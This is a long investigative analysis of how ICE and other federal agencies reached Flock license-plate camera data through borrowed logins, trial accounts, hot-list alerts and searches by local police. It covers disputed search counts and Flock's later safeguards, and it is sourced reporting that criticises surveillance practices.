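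The log shows 27 searches marked "Immigration" and 123 marked "ERO" under Troutman's name, the last of them at 4:20 a.m. on March 13. The next day, federal officials announced they had arrested 81 immigrants in an operation coordinated from Louisville. The timing suggests the searches were part of the operation. Nothing links the two more directly, because the user left the case number blank and the police found no files from the "Immigration" searches.

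ATF's Louisville office took part in the same operation and had its own Flock account. Its 120 immigration-related searches, most of them also marked "ERO," appear in the log as "ATF Louisville KY." This made ATF's involvement visible, whereas the DEA agent's searches looked like a city detective's.

The log seems to have misled the police department too. In the fall of 2025, when the Kentucky reporters asked about the searches, a police spokesperson said that those marked "Immigration" concerned criminal activity and that officials had found no evidence of misuse. The mayor's spokesperson suggested that officers used the word for drug-cartel cases. The department first announced on December 30 that a federal agent had run the searches.

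The police disciplined Troutman for sharing the password and a lieutenant for giving him inappropriate guidance. They also demoted an assistant chief for disobeying orders and withholding information from the police chief. Troutman's lawyer said Troutman had believed the DEA would use the login only for criminal investigations. The DEA did not dispute the findings, but said its agent had not known that the searches broke city policy.

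#### Loveland

Police in Loveland, Colorado, admitted giving ATF access to their Flock account for searches related to ICE, Boulder Reporting Lab noted. A federal agent ran 26 such searches between April 3 and April 25, 2025, according to a Colorado Sun fact-check (Tingley, 2026). It is unclear whether the agent used an officer's password or had a personal login. ATF's access was separate from the department's sharing with the Border Patrol.

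Denver withdrew its cameras from the national pool on April 8, while the agent was still using the account. But it continued to share data with Colorado police departments, including Loveland's, so the agent could still search Denver's cameras for the rest of the month. Denver later cut off Loveland's access.

Denver's log listed the searches under Loveland's name. The ACLU of Colorado reviewed the log and described more than two dozen searches "done by the Loveland Police Department for ICE." The ACLU knew about the federal agent only because Loveland had admitted sharing its access.

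The federal users in these cases came from the DEA or, in Atlanta, apparently from ATF. Neither agency is part of DHS, and no ICE employee is known to have used a police login in any of the cases. That may be why some officers thought the sharing was harmless. A department that would have refused ICE could trust a DEA agent it already worked with, as Troutman says he did. Louisville has since extended its immigration policy to cover requests from any federal law-enforcement agency.

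### The dispute over login security

Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argued that Flock could have made password sharing much harder by requiring multi-factor authentication, in which users provide a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phone. Flock confirmed to Congress in October 2025 that it offered this protection but did not require it. The two lawmakers asked the FTC to investigate, pointing out that the agency had treated the lack of such a requirement as an unfair business practice in at least four cases, including one against Uber.

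The lawmakers were also worried about hackers. Congressional staff used a search tool run by Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company, and found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Benn Jordan, a security researcher, sent the lawmakers a screenshot of a Russian-language crime forum where someone appeared to be selling Flock logins. Because most police customers had joined the national pool, one working password could give a hacker access to cameras across the country. The letter does not show that anyone used the stolen passwords to search Flock.

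Flock made multi-factor authentication the default in November 2024. Its chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said 97% of its police customers had turned it on, according to SC Media's *FTC sought to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity protections*. Flock has more than 5,000 police customers, so the remaining 3% would be about 150 agencies.

The default came too late for the known cases of password sharing or did not apply to them. Palos Heights turned on the extra step only after a 404 Media reporter identified the shared login. Louisville, a Flock customer since about 2021, began requiring it after its own investigation.

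It is less certain that the extra step would have stopped the DEA agents. Wyden and Krishnamoorthi wrote that officers would have had to approve each login from a new computer. In Louisville, Troutman might have approved the agent's computer for drug cases in 2024, and the agent could then have used it for immigration searches in 2025. The Palos Heights detective already let colleagues use his login and might have passed on the codes too. Still, officers would have had to take part in the sharing, and a request at an odd hour might have made them suspicious.

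Langley wrote that Flock made multi-factor authentication mandatory for everyone at the beginning of August 2026, nine months after the letter to the FTC. The requirement would not have stopped the ATF analyst in Richmond, who did not need to borrow a password because the police had granted access.

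## Automatic alerts for people sought by ICE

Flock's software checks every passing plate against lists of wanted vehicles, including one from ICE, and sends an alert when it finds a match. These hot-list alerts don't require anyone to run a search, unlike the ways of getting data described so far.

Most hot lists are unrelated to immigration. Flock's police customers commonly use lists from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI database that officers also check during traffic stops. The database had more than 17 million active records in 21 files in 2020, according to an archived copy of the FBI's *National Crime Information Center (NCIC)*. Seven files covered property, such as stolen vehicles. The other 14 covered people, such as missing persons and sex offenders, and included the Immigration Violator File.

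### Whom ICE puts on the list

Police agencies around the country add records to most of NCIC, but only ICE can add, change or remove records in the immigration file. The rules are in UCJIS's *Immigration Violator File* (2026), a chapter of the NCIC operating manual on a Utah state website for police. ICE must keep documents to support each record, and it sorts the records into three categories.

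| Category | People it covers | Basis for the record |
|---|---|---|
| Deported felon | People the US has deported after convictions for drug trafficking, firearms trafficking or serious violent crimes | The conviction and deportation |
| Absconder | People who have stayed in the country unlawfully despite a warrant for their removal | An administrative warrant |
| NSEERS | People who failed to comply with a national-security registration program | An administrative warrant |

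The Migration Policy Institute, a research group, listed the same three categories in a study from when the file was new. The FBI did not add the file to its formal privacy notice for NCIC until 2019.

The categories are narrower than the file's name suggests. They do not include someone who overstayed a visa but was never ordered to leave, so the officers who typed "immigration overstay" into Flock's reason field may have been looking for people not on this list.

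The second and third categories are based on administrative warrants, which ICE issues itself and no judge reviews. Police usually handle criminal warrants, which a judge issues after finding probable cause that someone has committed a crime. The *Immigration Enforcement Addendum* (2025), guidance from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), explains that administrative warrants are civil and do not meet the Fourth Amendment's probable-cause requirements. They don't allow local officers to enter private spaces, and they allow arrests only if the officers have 287(g) powers or their agency has a similar agreement with the federal government.

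The deported-felon category is closer to ordinary police work because returning to the United States without permission after deportation is a federal crime. But these records are not criminal warrants either. The manual requires ICE to leave the warrant-date field blank in every immigration record.

The list grew sharply in early 2025. Kaste (2025) reported for NPR that the Trump administration had recently added at least half a million immigration cases to NCIC. The police chiefs' association gave a similar number but attributed it to "reports," so it may not be independent confirmation. Terry Cunningham of the association told NPR he worried about an officer checking someone behind a 7-Eleven at two in the morning and getting a hit for "a civil detainer and not a criminal warrant."

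The half-million figure is the number of cases rather than cars. A Flock camera can match a record only if the record includes a plate, and there is no public figure for how many do.

### How ICE links a plate to a person

ICE may add a plate to someone's record if it has "reasonable grounds to believe that the subject may be operating" the vehicle. The person doesn't have to own it, so a spouse's, roommate's or employer's car could qualify.

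The standard for entering a stolen plate is more concrete. Another chapter of the manual, UCJIS's *License Plate File* (2026), allows an entry only if someone has reported the theft, and requires police to keep the report on file.

The manual does not specify where ICE should get the plate numbers. State vehicle registries are one possible source, since ICE already uses them to connect plates with names. *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline* (Marcos 2026) describes how ICE and CBP agents go to places they consider "target rich," pick out a car, look up its plate in a state registry, and check the registered owner's name against their own databases. This can take just minutes. With a hot list, ICE instead starts with a person it already wants and waits for an alert on the car.

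An immigration record stays in NCIC until ICE removes it. The license plate in the record usually expires sooner, at the end of the fourth calendar year after entry, so a plate entered in 2025 could cause alerts through 2029. Plates that never expire stay on the list until ICE removes them. In the meantime, the person could sell the car, stop borrowing it or leave the country, and ICE can correct the record only if it learns of the change.

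### From the FBI to a roadside camera

Police agencies get access to NCIC through a state public-safety organization. In Minnesota, for example, the FBI sent the state a file of wanted plates that local agencies could download for their plate readers, according to Minnesota BCA's *License Plate Recognition (LPR) User Guide* (2009). The guide allowed only the police agencies, not their technology vendors, to use the state's plate file.

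Flock now handles the comparison for its customers. Flock Safety's *The Hotlist* (2023) describes a connection to NCIC that updates daily and sends alerts in real time. If the update runs only once a day, a plate that ICE removes in the morning could still set off alerts that afternoon.

Businesses and neighborhood associations cannot use the NCIC lists. But if a shopping mall has signed an agreement to share its cameras with the local police, a listed car that passes one could set off an alert at the police station.

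Alerts go to the local police agency. Flock told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) that ICE does not receive them and that the FBI cannot see them once it has sent out the list. ICE therefore needs someone at the agency to pass on the location, just as it does when it asks an officer to run a search. But with alerts, ICE doesn't have to ask each time. It enters the plate in NCIC once, and every department that has turned on the immigration list checks for it.

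Flock customers can also create their own hot lists. An officer who looks up a plate for ICE can also set an alert for future sightings. The Washington Examiner mentioned this feature in an August 2026 article. One request could therefore lead to continuing surveillance, even in a department that has turned off the NCIC immigration list. None of the requests described earlier is known to have involved a custom list.

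### What an officer can do after an alert

If a camera detects a car linked to someone in the absconder category, the alert shows the officer where the car was a moment earlier, but not who was driving. The NCIC manual warns agencies not to act solely on a match in the immigration file.

The officer does not have to call ICE at this point, because the manual requires police to contact ICE only when they know where the person is and the person appears to match the record. A passing car does not establish either. If the officer stops the car and the driver seems to match, the department must call ICE's support center to confirm the person's status, and ICE then gives directions about arrest or detention.

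Under the manual, state and local law determines whether police may hold someone solely because of the immigration record. The manual makes no similar exception for the phone call. This could put officers in a difficult position in states that restrict what police may tell immigration authorities.

The police chiefs' association advises officers not to detain people based only on an administrative warrant. Instead, it recommends that they "inform ICE of the individual's location and status," while following any state law or local policy that limits cooperation. A department that follows this advice may help ICE find a person without making an arrest.

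Local police can also arrest someone on separate criminal charges, and the association advises them to notify ICE while they process the arrest. An officer following a car because of an alert may see the driver commit a traffic offense and stop the car for that. The stop would then officially have nothing to do with immigration, and it would be hard to tell from the arrest record that a camera alert had led to it.

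A department that receives an alert may be able to make the immigration arrest itself if it has deputised officers.

### Which departments have the list turned on

Many departments disclose that they use NCIC hot lists but not which ones. In Flock's settings, an administrator chooses them from a menu of topics such as "Stolen Vehicle," "Missing Person" and "Immigration Violator." To find out what departments had chosen, EFF filed dozens of public records requests for a printout, screenshot or export of the selections.

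Thirteen agencies had supplied documents by June 25, 2026, when Maass published the results. Some had the immigration list turned on, while others used NCIC lists but had left that one off. Police in Abington, Massachusetts, and Akron, Ohio, refused to release their settings.

The documents come directly from the settings, so they are good evidence for these agencies. But 13 agencies are too few to estimate how common the list is among thousands of police customers, especially since the agencies chose whether to answer.

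Sparks, Nevada, had the clearest conflict between a police department's settings and its policy. Police there used the immigration list, although the Sparks Police Department's *Transparency Portal* (2025) puts immigration enforcement first among the prohibited uses of its Flock data. EFF argues that using the list is itself immigration enforcement.

That argument is strongest for the absconder category, where a civil warrant may be the only basis for the record. It is weaker for deported felons, who may have committed another crime by returning. But "Immigration Violator" is a single menu item, so a department that wants alerts about deported felons also gets the civil cases. Sparks's policy has no exception for either group.

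It is unclear whether Flock turns the list on by default. EFF says departments select topics, which suggests that someone has to turn them on. Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data* reports that, according to Flock, agencies can "opt out" of immigration-related alerts, which suggests they are on by default. Both descriptions may be loosely worded. If the list is on by default, a department that never opened the menu could be checking every passing car for ICE without having decided to.

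To turn the list off, an administrator unticks "Immigration Violator" in the NCIC menu. The department can keep its alerts for stolen cars and missing people. It can also keep alerts for people with criminal warrants, which NCIC stores in a separate file. EFF calls this an easy fix but warns that a new policy, a staff change or a mistake could turn the list back on.

### Flock's position on immigration alerts

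Flock treats use of the immigration list, like data sharing, as a decision for its customers. Its communications director, Holly Beilin, told Security Systems News that elected bodies should decide what public safety means locally, and that "in some communities, that may mean enforcing immigration violations."

This answer is more candid than the one on Flock's website. In January 2026, the company's page about ICE said that Flock "does not work with" the agency and did not mention hot lists. ICE has no direct access to the alerts, but Flock's software compares passing cars with a list that ICE writes. Many readers would consider that a form of working with ICE, even if a police department turned the list on.

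Flock Safety also described filters on that page that block searches for prohibited purposes, including immigration enforcement. The filters apply automatically where state law bans such searches, and departments elsewhere can turn them on. But they would not stop an alert, which involves no search or typed reason. To stop alerts, a department would also have to turn off the list.

Flock told EFF that local agencies add and remove plates on the NCIC list. They do this for stolen cars, but they have no control over the immigration file. If ICE attaches the wrong plate to someone's record, a police department can ignore the alerts or turn off the whole list, but it cannot correct the entry.

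### How many alerts and arrests there have been

Nobody appears to have published a count of immigration alerts from Flock cameras or of the arrests that followed. The audit logs that exposed the Border Patrol's searches don't list alerts, and EFF's documents show whether a department had turned on the list but not whether any car matched it.

The Sparks portal gives some idea of how many alerts of all kinds a department can receive. In the 30 days before November 18, 2025, the city's 45 cameras detected about 404,000 vehicles and produced 4,148 hot-list hits, or nearly 140 a day. Sparks police ran only 664 searches in the same period. The portal does not divide the hits by list, so the immigration share could be large or close to zero. EFF published its findings seven months later, so the police may not have had the immigration list turned on that month.

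Flock and its customers are best placed to count the alerts. ICE could count the calls it receives about people in the file, but officers may also call after ordinary traffic stops, so the total would not show how often a camera had found a person's car.

### Wrong alerts

There is no public error rate for immigration alerts either. The best available evidence concerns other hot lists. In an August 2026 letter to Flock's chief executive, Senator Josh Hawley wrote that 71% of one California police department's alerts were wrong. He also cited a Los Angeles audit, which found that over two months officers had stopped 161 vehicles incorrectly flagged as stolen. The city's police dropped their Flock contract after the audit.

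These figures show that wrong alerts can be common and that officers sometimes act on them. But the letter does not give the number of alerts behind the 71%, the total number of stops in Los Angeles, or the number of errors caused by misread plates and by outdated lists. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 100 incidents involving plate readers, including wrongful stops and detentions, but a collection of known cases cannot show how often errors happen.

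Misread plates should be about as common for immigration alerts as for stolen cars, because the same cameras read both. Outdated records could be a bigger problem, since ICE may link a person to a car they only borrow and the plate can stay on the list for years. Even when the plate and the record are correct, the driver may be someone else. With a stolen car, police have reason to stop whoever is driving, but an immigration alert concerns a particular person.

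Sparks requires a person to verify each hit before officers act on it. Checking the photograph should catch a misread plate, but it is much less likely to show whether ICE's target is in the car.

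## How often the searches happened

Searches leave better records than alerts. Reporters, researchers, police auditors and Flock have published more than a dozen counts of searches by federal agencies or for immigration purposes. The counts range from a few dozen to more than 15,000, mainly because the people counting had different logs and looked for different things in them.

The largest count comes from Columbus, Ohio, where an audit released by the city's police in July 2026 found up to 15,577 searches of their network for possible immigration reasons, according to WYSO's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026). The search log goes back to November 2023 and contains 19.6 million searches, according to WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). The Border Patrol, DHS and other federal agencies ran more than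 700 of the immigration-related searches, and agencies with 287(g) agreements ran about 600. Police without such an agreement ran most of the rest, and Columbus's own officers ran 20.

Counts from other cities are smaller. Ban the Cams' *Immigration-Related Searches of Denver Flock Camera Data* (2025), a summary of a Colorado Newsline investigation, reports more than 1,400 searches for Denver, about 690 of them after Trump took office. In California, Santa Cruz Local's *Dozens of California agencies shared license plate data with feds* (2025) counted nearly 4,000 searches of Santa Cruz's cameras by 32 agencies in the state. The site's *ICE accessed Capitola license plate data, police say it was a mistake* (2025) reported just over 200 for neighboring Capitola. News 5 Cleveland's *Shaker Heights changes Flock camera policy* reported 282 in four months for Shaker Heights, Ohio. The Virginia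 total of nearly 3,000 comes from WHRO's *Virginia surveillance network tapped thousands of times for immigration cases* (2025).

| Source | Period | What was counted | Route it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock, quoted by Wyden | March 3 to May 1, 2025 | About 175 searches by HSI | Trial account |
| Flock, quoted by Wyden | May 9 to August 24, 2025 | About 200 searches by CBP | Trial account |
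| University of Washington Center for Human Rights | May to August 2025 | Thousands of Border Patrol entries in 17 agencies' logs | CBP's trial account, through lookups and one-to-one sharing |
| Boulder Reporting Lab | Until June 2025 | More than 100 Border Patrol searches in one city's log | CBP's trial account, through national lookup |
| 404 Media | June 2024 to May 2025 | More than 4,000 searches with immigration-related terms in Danville's log | Police searches, requested or not |
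| The Barbed Wire | June 2024 to spring 2025 | 307 searches by Texas agencies in the same log | Police searches, requested or not |
| WHRO | June 2024 to June 2025 | Nearly 3,000 searches in two Virginia agencies' logs | Police searches, requested or not |
| Ban the Cams | Until summer 2025 | More than 1,400 searches of Denver's data | Mixed |
| Santa Cruz Local | January 2024 to February 2025 | More than 200 searches of Capitola's data | Mostly out-of-state police |
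| Santa Cruz Local | June 2024 to October 2025 | Nearly 4,000 searches of Santa Cruz's data | California police, mostly naming HSI |
| News 5 Cleveland | Four months | 282 searches of Shaker Heights's data | Outside agencies |
| WYSO and WYSU | November 2023 to mid-2026 | Up to 15,577 searches of Columbus's data | Mixed |
| 404 Media | January 2026 | 38 searches by Florida's wildlife police | Deputised officers |
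| WKMS | February and March 2025 | 150 searches by a DEA agent in Louisville | Borrowed password |

The last column is often vague because a Network Audit doesn't separate the routes.

### One search, thousands of entries

Each of the "ICE+ERO" searches that Dallas police ran on March 6, 2025, covered 6,674 networks, so a single search could appear in thousands of Network Audits. Adding up the entries in all of those logs would count one officer's lookup of one plate as thousands of searches.

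The 2025 part of Danville's log contains 17 Dallas searches with that label. If each reached that many networks, together they left up to 113,000 entries around the country.

The duplication appears in records from two cities. At 2:41 a.m. on January 1, a Dallas officer ran a search that covered both Capitola, California, and Mukilteo, Washington. Capitola had released its log without the reasons for searches, but Mukilteo's entry for the same time listed the reason as "ICE+ERO." Santa Cruz Local used such matches to fill in the reasons missing from Capitola's log. The same method could remove duplicates from a combined count if enough cities released their logs with exact times.

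Without that work, the totals in the table can't be added. The Dallas searches could appear in the Virginia, Danville, Denver and Columbus totals. Some rows are part of others, such as the 307 Texas searches, which come from Danville's log. Even the Virginia total may count some searches twice. Of the 12.7 million entries in its two logs, nearly 7 million are searches of Bridgewater's images. Two small agencies are unlikely to have attracted that many searches separately, so many entries in the two logs probably record the same nationwide searches.

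The number of people whom officers looked up for immigration reasons is also smaller than the number of searches, because officers can search for the same person many times, but nobody has published it. In July 2025, after a driver fled and hit a Norfolk officer, the city's police ran nearly 900 searches for the car, according to WVTF's *Virginia police search vehicle surveillance data 24/7* (2026). EFF found that the Border Patrol ran seven searches for a motorist who had shown agents his middle finger and then allegedly forced one of their vehicles to brake.

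### Did CBP run 200 searches or thousands?

Copies of the same searches in different agencies' logs could explain much of the difference between Flock's figure of about 200 CBP searches and the thousands of Border Patrol entries that University of Washington researchers found. If each of 200 searches had covered all 17 agencies whose logs list the Border Patrol, the logs would contain 3,400 entries.

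The realistic maximum is lower because most of the logs end before the trial did. Five appear to cover nearly all of it, nine stop in July, two stop in May, and East Wenatchee's begins in July. At a steady pace, 200 searches would have left about 2,600 entries in these files. The researchers found that searches peaked in July and August, which would reduce that number somewhat. "Thousands" presumably means at least 2,000, so Flock's figure is still consistent with that, but only narrowly.

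The researchers also recorded dozens of different Border Patrol users. That doesn't establish whether there were more than 200 searches, since 40 people running five searches each over fifteen weeks would make 200.

A count from a single city is a better test, because one search should appear only once in its log. Boulder Reporting Lab found that more than 100 Border Patrol searches included Boulder's cameras before the city left the national pool in June 2025. CBP's trial had begun on May 9, so it was at most half over by then. If the Border Patrol searched more often in July and August, as the Washington logs indicate, the total must have been higher than 200.

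The true figure probably wasn't many times higher. In Columbus, which seems to have stayed in the national pool until 2026, all federal agencies together made just over 700 searches in more than two and a half years. That count is weaker evidence if the police included only federal searches that looked immigration-related. Mukilteo's police chief learned of more than 1,000 federal searches of the city's data, but those could include searches by HSI, the firearms bureau and others.

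Double counting can therefore explain most of the gap, though probably not all of it. Flock may have left out some searches, or it may have counted something narrower, such as plates. Its rebuttal to the Washington study gave no search count of its own. Counting the Border Patrol entries in one log that covers the whole trial, such as Renton's, would largely settle whether the total was 200, as Flock said, or 600.

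### Errors in keyword counts

Most of the other totals come from searching the reason field for words such as "ICE" or "immigration." This method counts some searches that had nothing to do with deportation and misses others that did.

#### Searches that shouldn't be included

Searches that name HSI are the hardest to classify. In Santa Cruz, activists found more than 3,700 searches with terms related to immigration and customs enforcement between June 2024 and August 2025. More than 2,700 of them named HSI, and nearly 900 named ICE, according to Lookout, a local news site. Leaving out the HSI searches would cut the total by almost three quarters. The police chief, Bernie Escalante, said it was difficult to tell which searches concerned immigration without looking much deeper.

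The choice of keywords used to count searches also makes it hard to compare places. 404 Media noted that many of the Danville searches named HSI. WHRO counted searches using the terms "ICE," "ERO," "immigration" and "deportee," so a search marked only "HSI" would add to the Danville total but not to Virginia's.

Even the reason "immigration" can be misleading. The Missouri State Highway Patrol said one search logged that way was linked to possible human trafficking. That is plausible, since trafficking victims and suspects are often foreign citizens, but nobody outside the patrol can check it from the log.

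Abbreviations are even harder to interpret. The University of Washington researchers originally listed a SeaTac officer's search, marked "bp", as one possibly done as a favor for the Border Patrol. The city then told them that "bp" meant the Bellevue Police. The researchers removed the example from their findings but said they could not verify either reading.

#### Searches that keywords miss

These counts leave out searches for which the officer typed only "investigation" as the reason. Wyden's six-month dataset contains roughly 1.6 million of them, 14% of the total. If just one in 400 had been for immigration, that would equal the number of immigration-related searches in the Danville log, which covers almost twice as long a period.

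Using ten months of records and a broader definition of vague reasons, EFF put the share of searches with such reasons at about 20% of more than 12 million, or some 2.4 million. The two datasets may overlap, so these figures shouldn't be added either.

Any estimate of how many vague searches were for immigration is mostly guesswork. In Columbus, about 0.08% of searches had a possible immigration reason. If the 1.6 million vague searches resembled the others, the same share would be about 1,300 hidden immigration searches in six months. That is substantial next to the Danville total, but not many times larger.

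The number of hidden immigration searches could be far higher if officers used vague words to conceal them. Wyden thinks they did, and called the searches found so far "likely just the tip of the iceberg." That seems doubtful in Texas and Florida, where cooperating with ICE is legal and many officers openly typed "immigration." Concealment is more plausible in California. Santa Cruz Local found few searches with immigration terms after July 2025, once press reports had exposed the practice. But many of the same agencies ran hundreds of searches from August onward with no case number and no reason beyond "investigation."

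This pattern could mean that officers hid the same work under another word. It could also mean that they began obeying the law after reporters caught them breaking it, while their colleagues kept typing "investigation" as they always had. Police often enter vague reasons even when they have nothing to hide. In the Norfolk chase, officers looking for the same car gave reasons that included "inv," "NPD" and "123."

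Newer logs may be less useful for counting immigration searches. 404 Media reported that Flock has made the entries vaguer and that authorities have advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons. So a fall in searches marked as immigration-related after 2025 would not be good evidence that such searches had stopped.

### Capitola's three million searches

Capitola, a small seaside city, has ten Flock cameras. In 2024 and early 2025, federal and out-of-state agencies searched its data more than three million times. The figure sometimes appears in discussions of immigration enforcement. In *Inside the Fight Against the Growing US Surveillance State*, Hicks wrote that ICE and the Border Patrol can often access local scans, then gave Capitola's three million searches as an example.

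But Capitola had turned on national lookup, and the three million includes out-of-state searches for all purposes, including finding stolen cars. Such totals are normal, since EFF says that other agencies commonly search one city's system hundreds of thousands of times a month. Signal Cleveland's *Cleveland may extend its Flock license plate reader contract* reports that police from around the country most often gave drugs as their reason for searching Cleveland's system, closely followed by vehicle theft.

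Santa Cruz Local identified at least 190 searches that police ran for ICE, and just over 200 related to immigration in general. That is about one in every 15,000 outside searches. The true number is probably higher, because the reporter could recover a reason only when the same search appeared in Mukilteo's or Danville's log. Danville's log starts in June 2024, several months into the period the reporter examined.

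The three million figure is still relevant to California's ban on out-of-state sharing, because even a search from Georgia for a stolen car could violate the ban. It is also a fair measure of how widely Capitola had made its data available.

### Is abuse "statistically negligible"?

Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, has argued that credibly alleged abuses have been statistically negligible across the communities using the devices, and the logs give him some support. Even in Columbus, where the police cast a wide net, possible immigration searches made up about one in 1,260 searches, and in Shaker Heights they made up roughly one in 2,500.

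The problem with Haley's comparison is that a small share of searches can still affect a large share of communities, because a single search, like those in Dallas, can reach thousands of them. Knowing that most other searches were about stolen cars does little to reassure a city that had promised its residents that nobody would use its cameras for deportations.

The term "abuse" also excludes most of the disputed searches. Houston police typed "immigration" 106 times, but this was probably lawful in Texas, so Flock could reasonably not count those searches as abuse. People in Danville or Capitola would therefore learn very little from a low rate of abuse, as Flock uses the term, about how often police had searched their cameras for immigration reasons.

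The number of credible allegations also depends on how closely anyone checks for misuse. Wyden criticized Flock for not proactively auditing its customers' searches, and local audits can miss obvious problems. In September 2026, Columbus paused its use of the cameras after discovering that an officer had searched for one plate dozens of times in 2024, apparently for no investigation. The police audit earlier that year had not flagged the searches, according to WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026). In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, Hawley described an officer whose misuse was discovered only because a private citizen looked up a plate on a public website.

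Neither case concerned immigration, and two missed cases don't prove that there are thousands more. But they make it hard to treat a low number of allegations as evidence of few abuses. Haley's claim holds for searches that officers openly labeled as immigration-related, measured as a share of all searches, but there is no good evidence that it holds more broadly.

### The best estimate for each route

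Flock's figure of about 175 searches through HSI's trial accounts is reasonable, and a newspaper's count from a few small Washington cities was about the same. For CBP's trial accounts, the evidence supports a range from about 200 to perhaps 1,000 searches. The lower number is Flock's and is probably a little too low, judging by the evidence from Boulder. The upper number is a loose limit based on the federal searches in Mukilteo's log.

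Federal staff used police logins for at least 190 known immigration-related searches: 150 in Louisville, 26 in Loveland and a handful in Richmond, Atlanta and Palos Heights. These counts don't overlap, because each case involved a different account. The total is a minimum, since a borrowed password normally leaves no sign of who used it.

Columbus's log contains about 600 searches by agencies with 287(g) agreements, which is a reasonable minimum for searches by deputised officers. The total is probably much higher, because the Florida Highway Patrol alone ran roughly 370 searches of Louisville's cameras in half a year. Setting an upper limit would require the agencies' own logs.

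**Searches by other local police.** Danville's log contains more than 4,000 searches in eleven months, or about 360 a month. Columbus's contains up to 14,300, or about 450 a month, after subtracting those by federal and 287(g) agencies. Both totals include searches for criminal cases, and Danville's also includes searches by some deputised officers. Neither includes searches confined to other states. Southern California agencies ran more than 100 of these for ICE and CBP in one month, according to The Markup's *California police are illegally sharing license plate data with ICE* (2025).

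The best available estimate for the country is therefore a few hundred openly labeled searches a month, but this doesn't measure how often ICE asked for help. Few departments have confirmed such requests. The sheriff's office in Warren County, which ran more immigration-related searches than any other agency in Virginia, told WHRO that federal immigration authorities had requested the searches.

Shared lookups have no separate total because they determine how many cameras a search covers rather than how many searches take place. The evidence does not support even an estimated range for automatic alerts.

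## What Flock changed and which routes stayed open

Many of these searches took place before Flock had finished changing its software. Between June 2025 and August 2026, the company added more than a dozen safeguards. Some of them worked, and HSI and CBP no longer seem to have accounts. But most of the known immigration searches came from local police, and the changes did much less to prevent those.

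### Keyword filters

In June 2025, Flock began blocking some searches based on the reason an officer typed. If the reason contains a word connected with immigration or reproductive health care, the search leaves out the cameras that the filter protects. Flock Safety lists Illinois and Colorado as the first states with the immigration filter, followed by California in July and by New Jersey, Oregon, Vermont and Washington in August. Since November 2025, any agency in the country has been able to turn it on.

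The filter blocks a search only on the protected cameras. An officer in Houston who types "immigration" should therefore get no results from cameras in Danville, Illinois, but could still get results from cameras in Texas.

Officers openly typed "ICE" or "immigration" in thousands of the searches in Danville's log. The filter should now stop searches like those, but not searches where the officer types something else. Wyden announced in July 2025 that Flock would extend the filter to Oregon, his state. By October he was calling it "meaningless," because an officer could enter "investigation" or "crime," and a city can't control what officers elsewhere type. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) adds that police soon found that even "hehehe" would work. Neither Wyden nor the ACLU counted how many officers had evaded the filter this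 way, but vague reasons were already common before it existed.

The filter also makes immigration searches harder to count. In January 2026, Flock Safety wrote that prohibited searches are not "stored, or logged on the cameras where they are blocked." A city with the filter apparently can't see in its Network Audit how many immigration searches outsiders attempted. The filter alone could explain why searches with immigration terms became rare in Santa Cruz after July 2025, the month California's filter began. Some officers may have tried again with a vaguer reason.

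In states where Flock doesn't apply the filter automatically, customers have to turn it on themselves. The Alvin school district in Texas and Ball State University in Indiana had immigration searches in their logs for January 2026, two months after the filter became available to everyone, presumably because neither had turned it on.

Virginia and California have stronger protection because Flock also blocked agencies there from sharing with other states, whatever reason an officer gives for a search. In July 2025, it revoked all out-of-state sharing for Virginia agencies and began requiring a case number for every search there. California agencies had already lost national lookup and can no longer share one-to-one with agencies outside the state.

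Flock has given two dates for revoking the last of California agencies' data shares with out-of-state agencies. Its February 2026 email to California agencies gives June 2025, while the timeline on its website gives November. A city trying to find out who could search its cameras that summer would need to know which is right. Either way, the cutoff doesn't stop California's own police from running searches for ICE, as several departments did in 2025.

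### Federal accounts and the January 2026 switch

When Flock paused CBP's trial in August 2025, it also limited what any federal account could do. In a company statement that month, Langley admitted that Flock had not created "distinct permissions" for federal users. Flock then made federal users a separate type of organization and promised to identify them as federal in every sharing request and audit.

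The label was not entirely new, since a Yakima sharing report from May 2025 already marked HSI as "[Federal]." Flock's more important change was to remove federal accounts from statewide and national lookup, so those accounts can now search only the cameras of customers that share with them one-to-one.

The removal should prevent a repeat of what happened in Renton, where the Border Patrol could search the city's cameras even though the police had never agreed to share with it. Whether the removal worked is hard to confirm from the logs, because the Border Patrol's account closed at about the same time.

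Three days after Flock announced the pause, Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the libertarian-leaning Institute for Justice, said it would do "very little" to keep data from the federal government. He pointed out in the firm's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) that agents could still ask other customers to run searches or share their logins. Police in Carrollton, Georgia, later confirmed that he was right about the requests.

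In January 2026, Flock added a control that lets an agency "turn off all Federal Sharing with a single toggle in Admin Settings." Flock says little more about it, but the earlier changes make its effect fairly clear. Federal accounts were already out of the lookups, so only one-to-one sharing was left to turn off. An administrator can now cut off every federal customer at once, including national parks, veterans' hospitals and military bases, instead of removing them individually.

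Flock doesn't say whether the switch deletes existing shares or only suspends them. The company also says federal sharing is off by default. This presumably means that a federal agency has no access until a department agrees to give it, since otherwise there would be nothing for the switch to turn off.

For now, the switch makes little difference to ICE. Flock says both DHS trials are over and no DHS agency has a contract, so there should be no ICE account to shut out. The switch would matter if Flock signed up a DHS agency later. It doesn't stop a police officer from searching on ICE's behalf, because the software treats that as an ordinary police search. A city council told that its police have "turned off federal sharing" could easily think that these searches are blocked too.

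### Offense types, case codes and lockouts

Since December 2025, officers have had to choose an offense type for every search from a menu based on the FBI's standard crime categories. The menu seems to include immigration, since some officers chose "Immigration (civil/administrative)" in January 2026. The choice did not block any searches at first, but it made the logs easier to interpret.

In August 2026, Langley announced that cities would be able to use these offense types to limit what outsiders search for. For example, one city could let another search its cameras for stolen cars, missing people and violent crime, but not for immigration enforcement.

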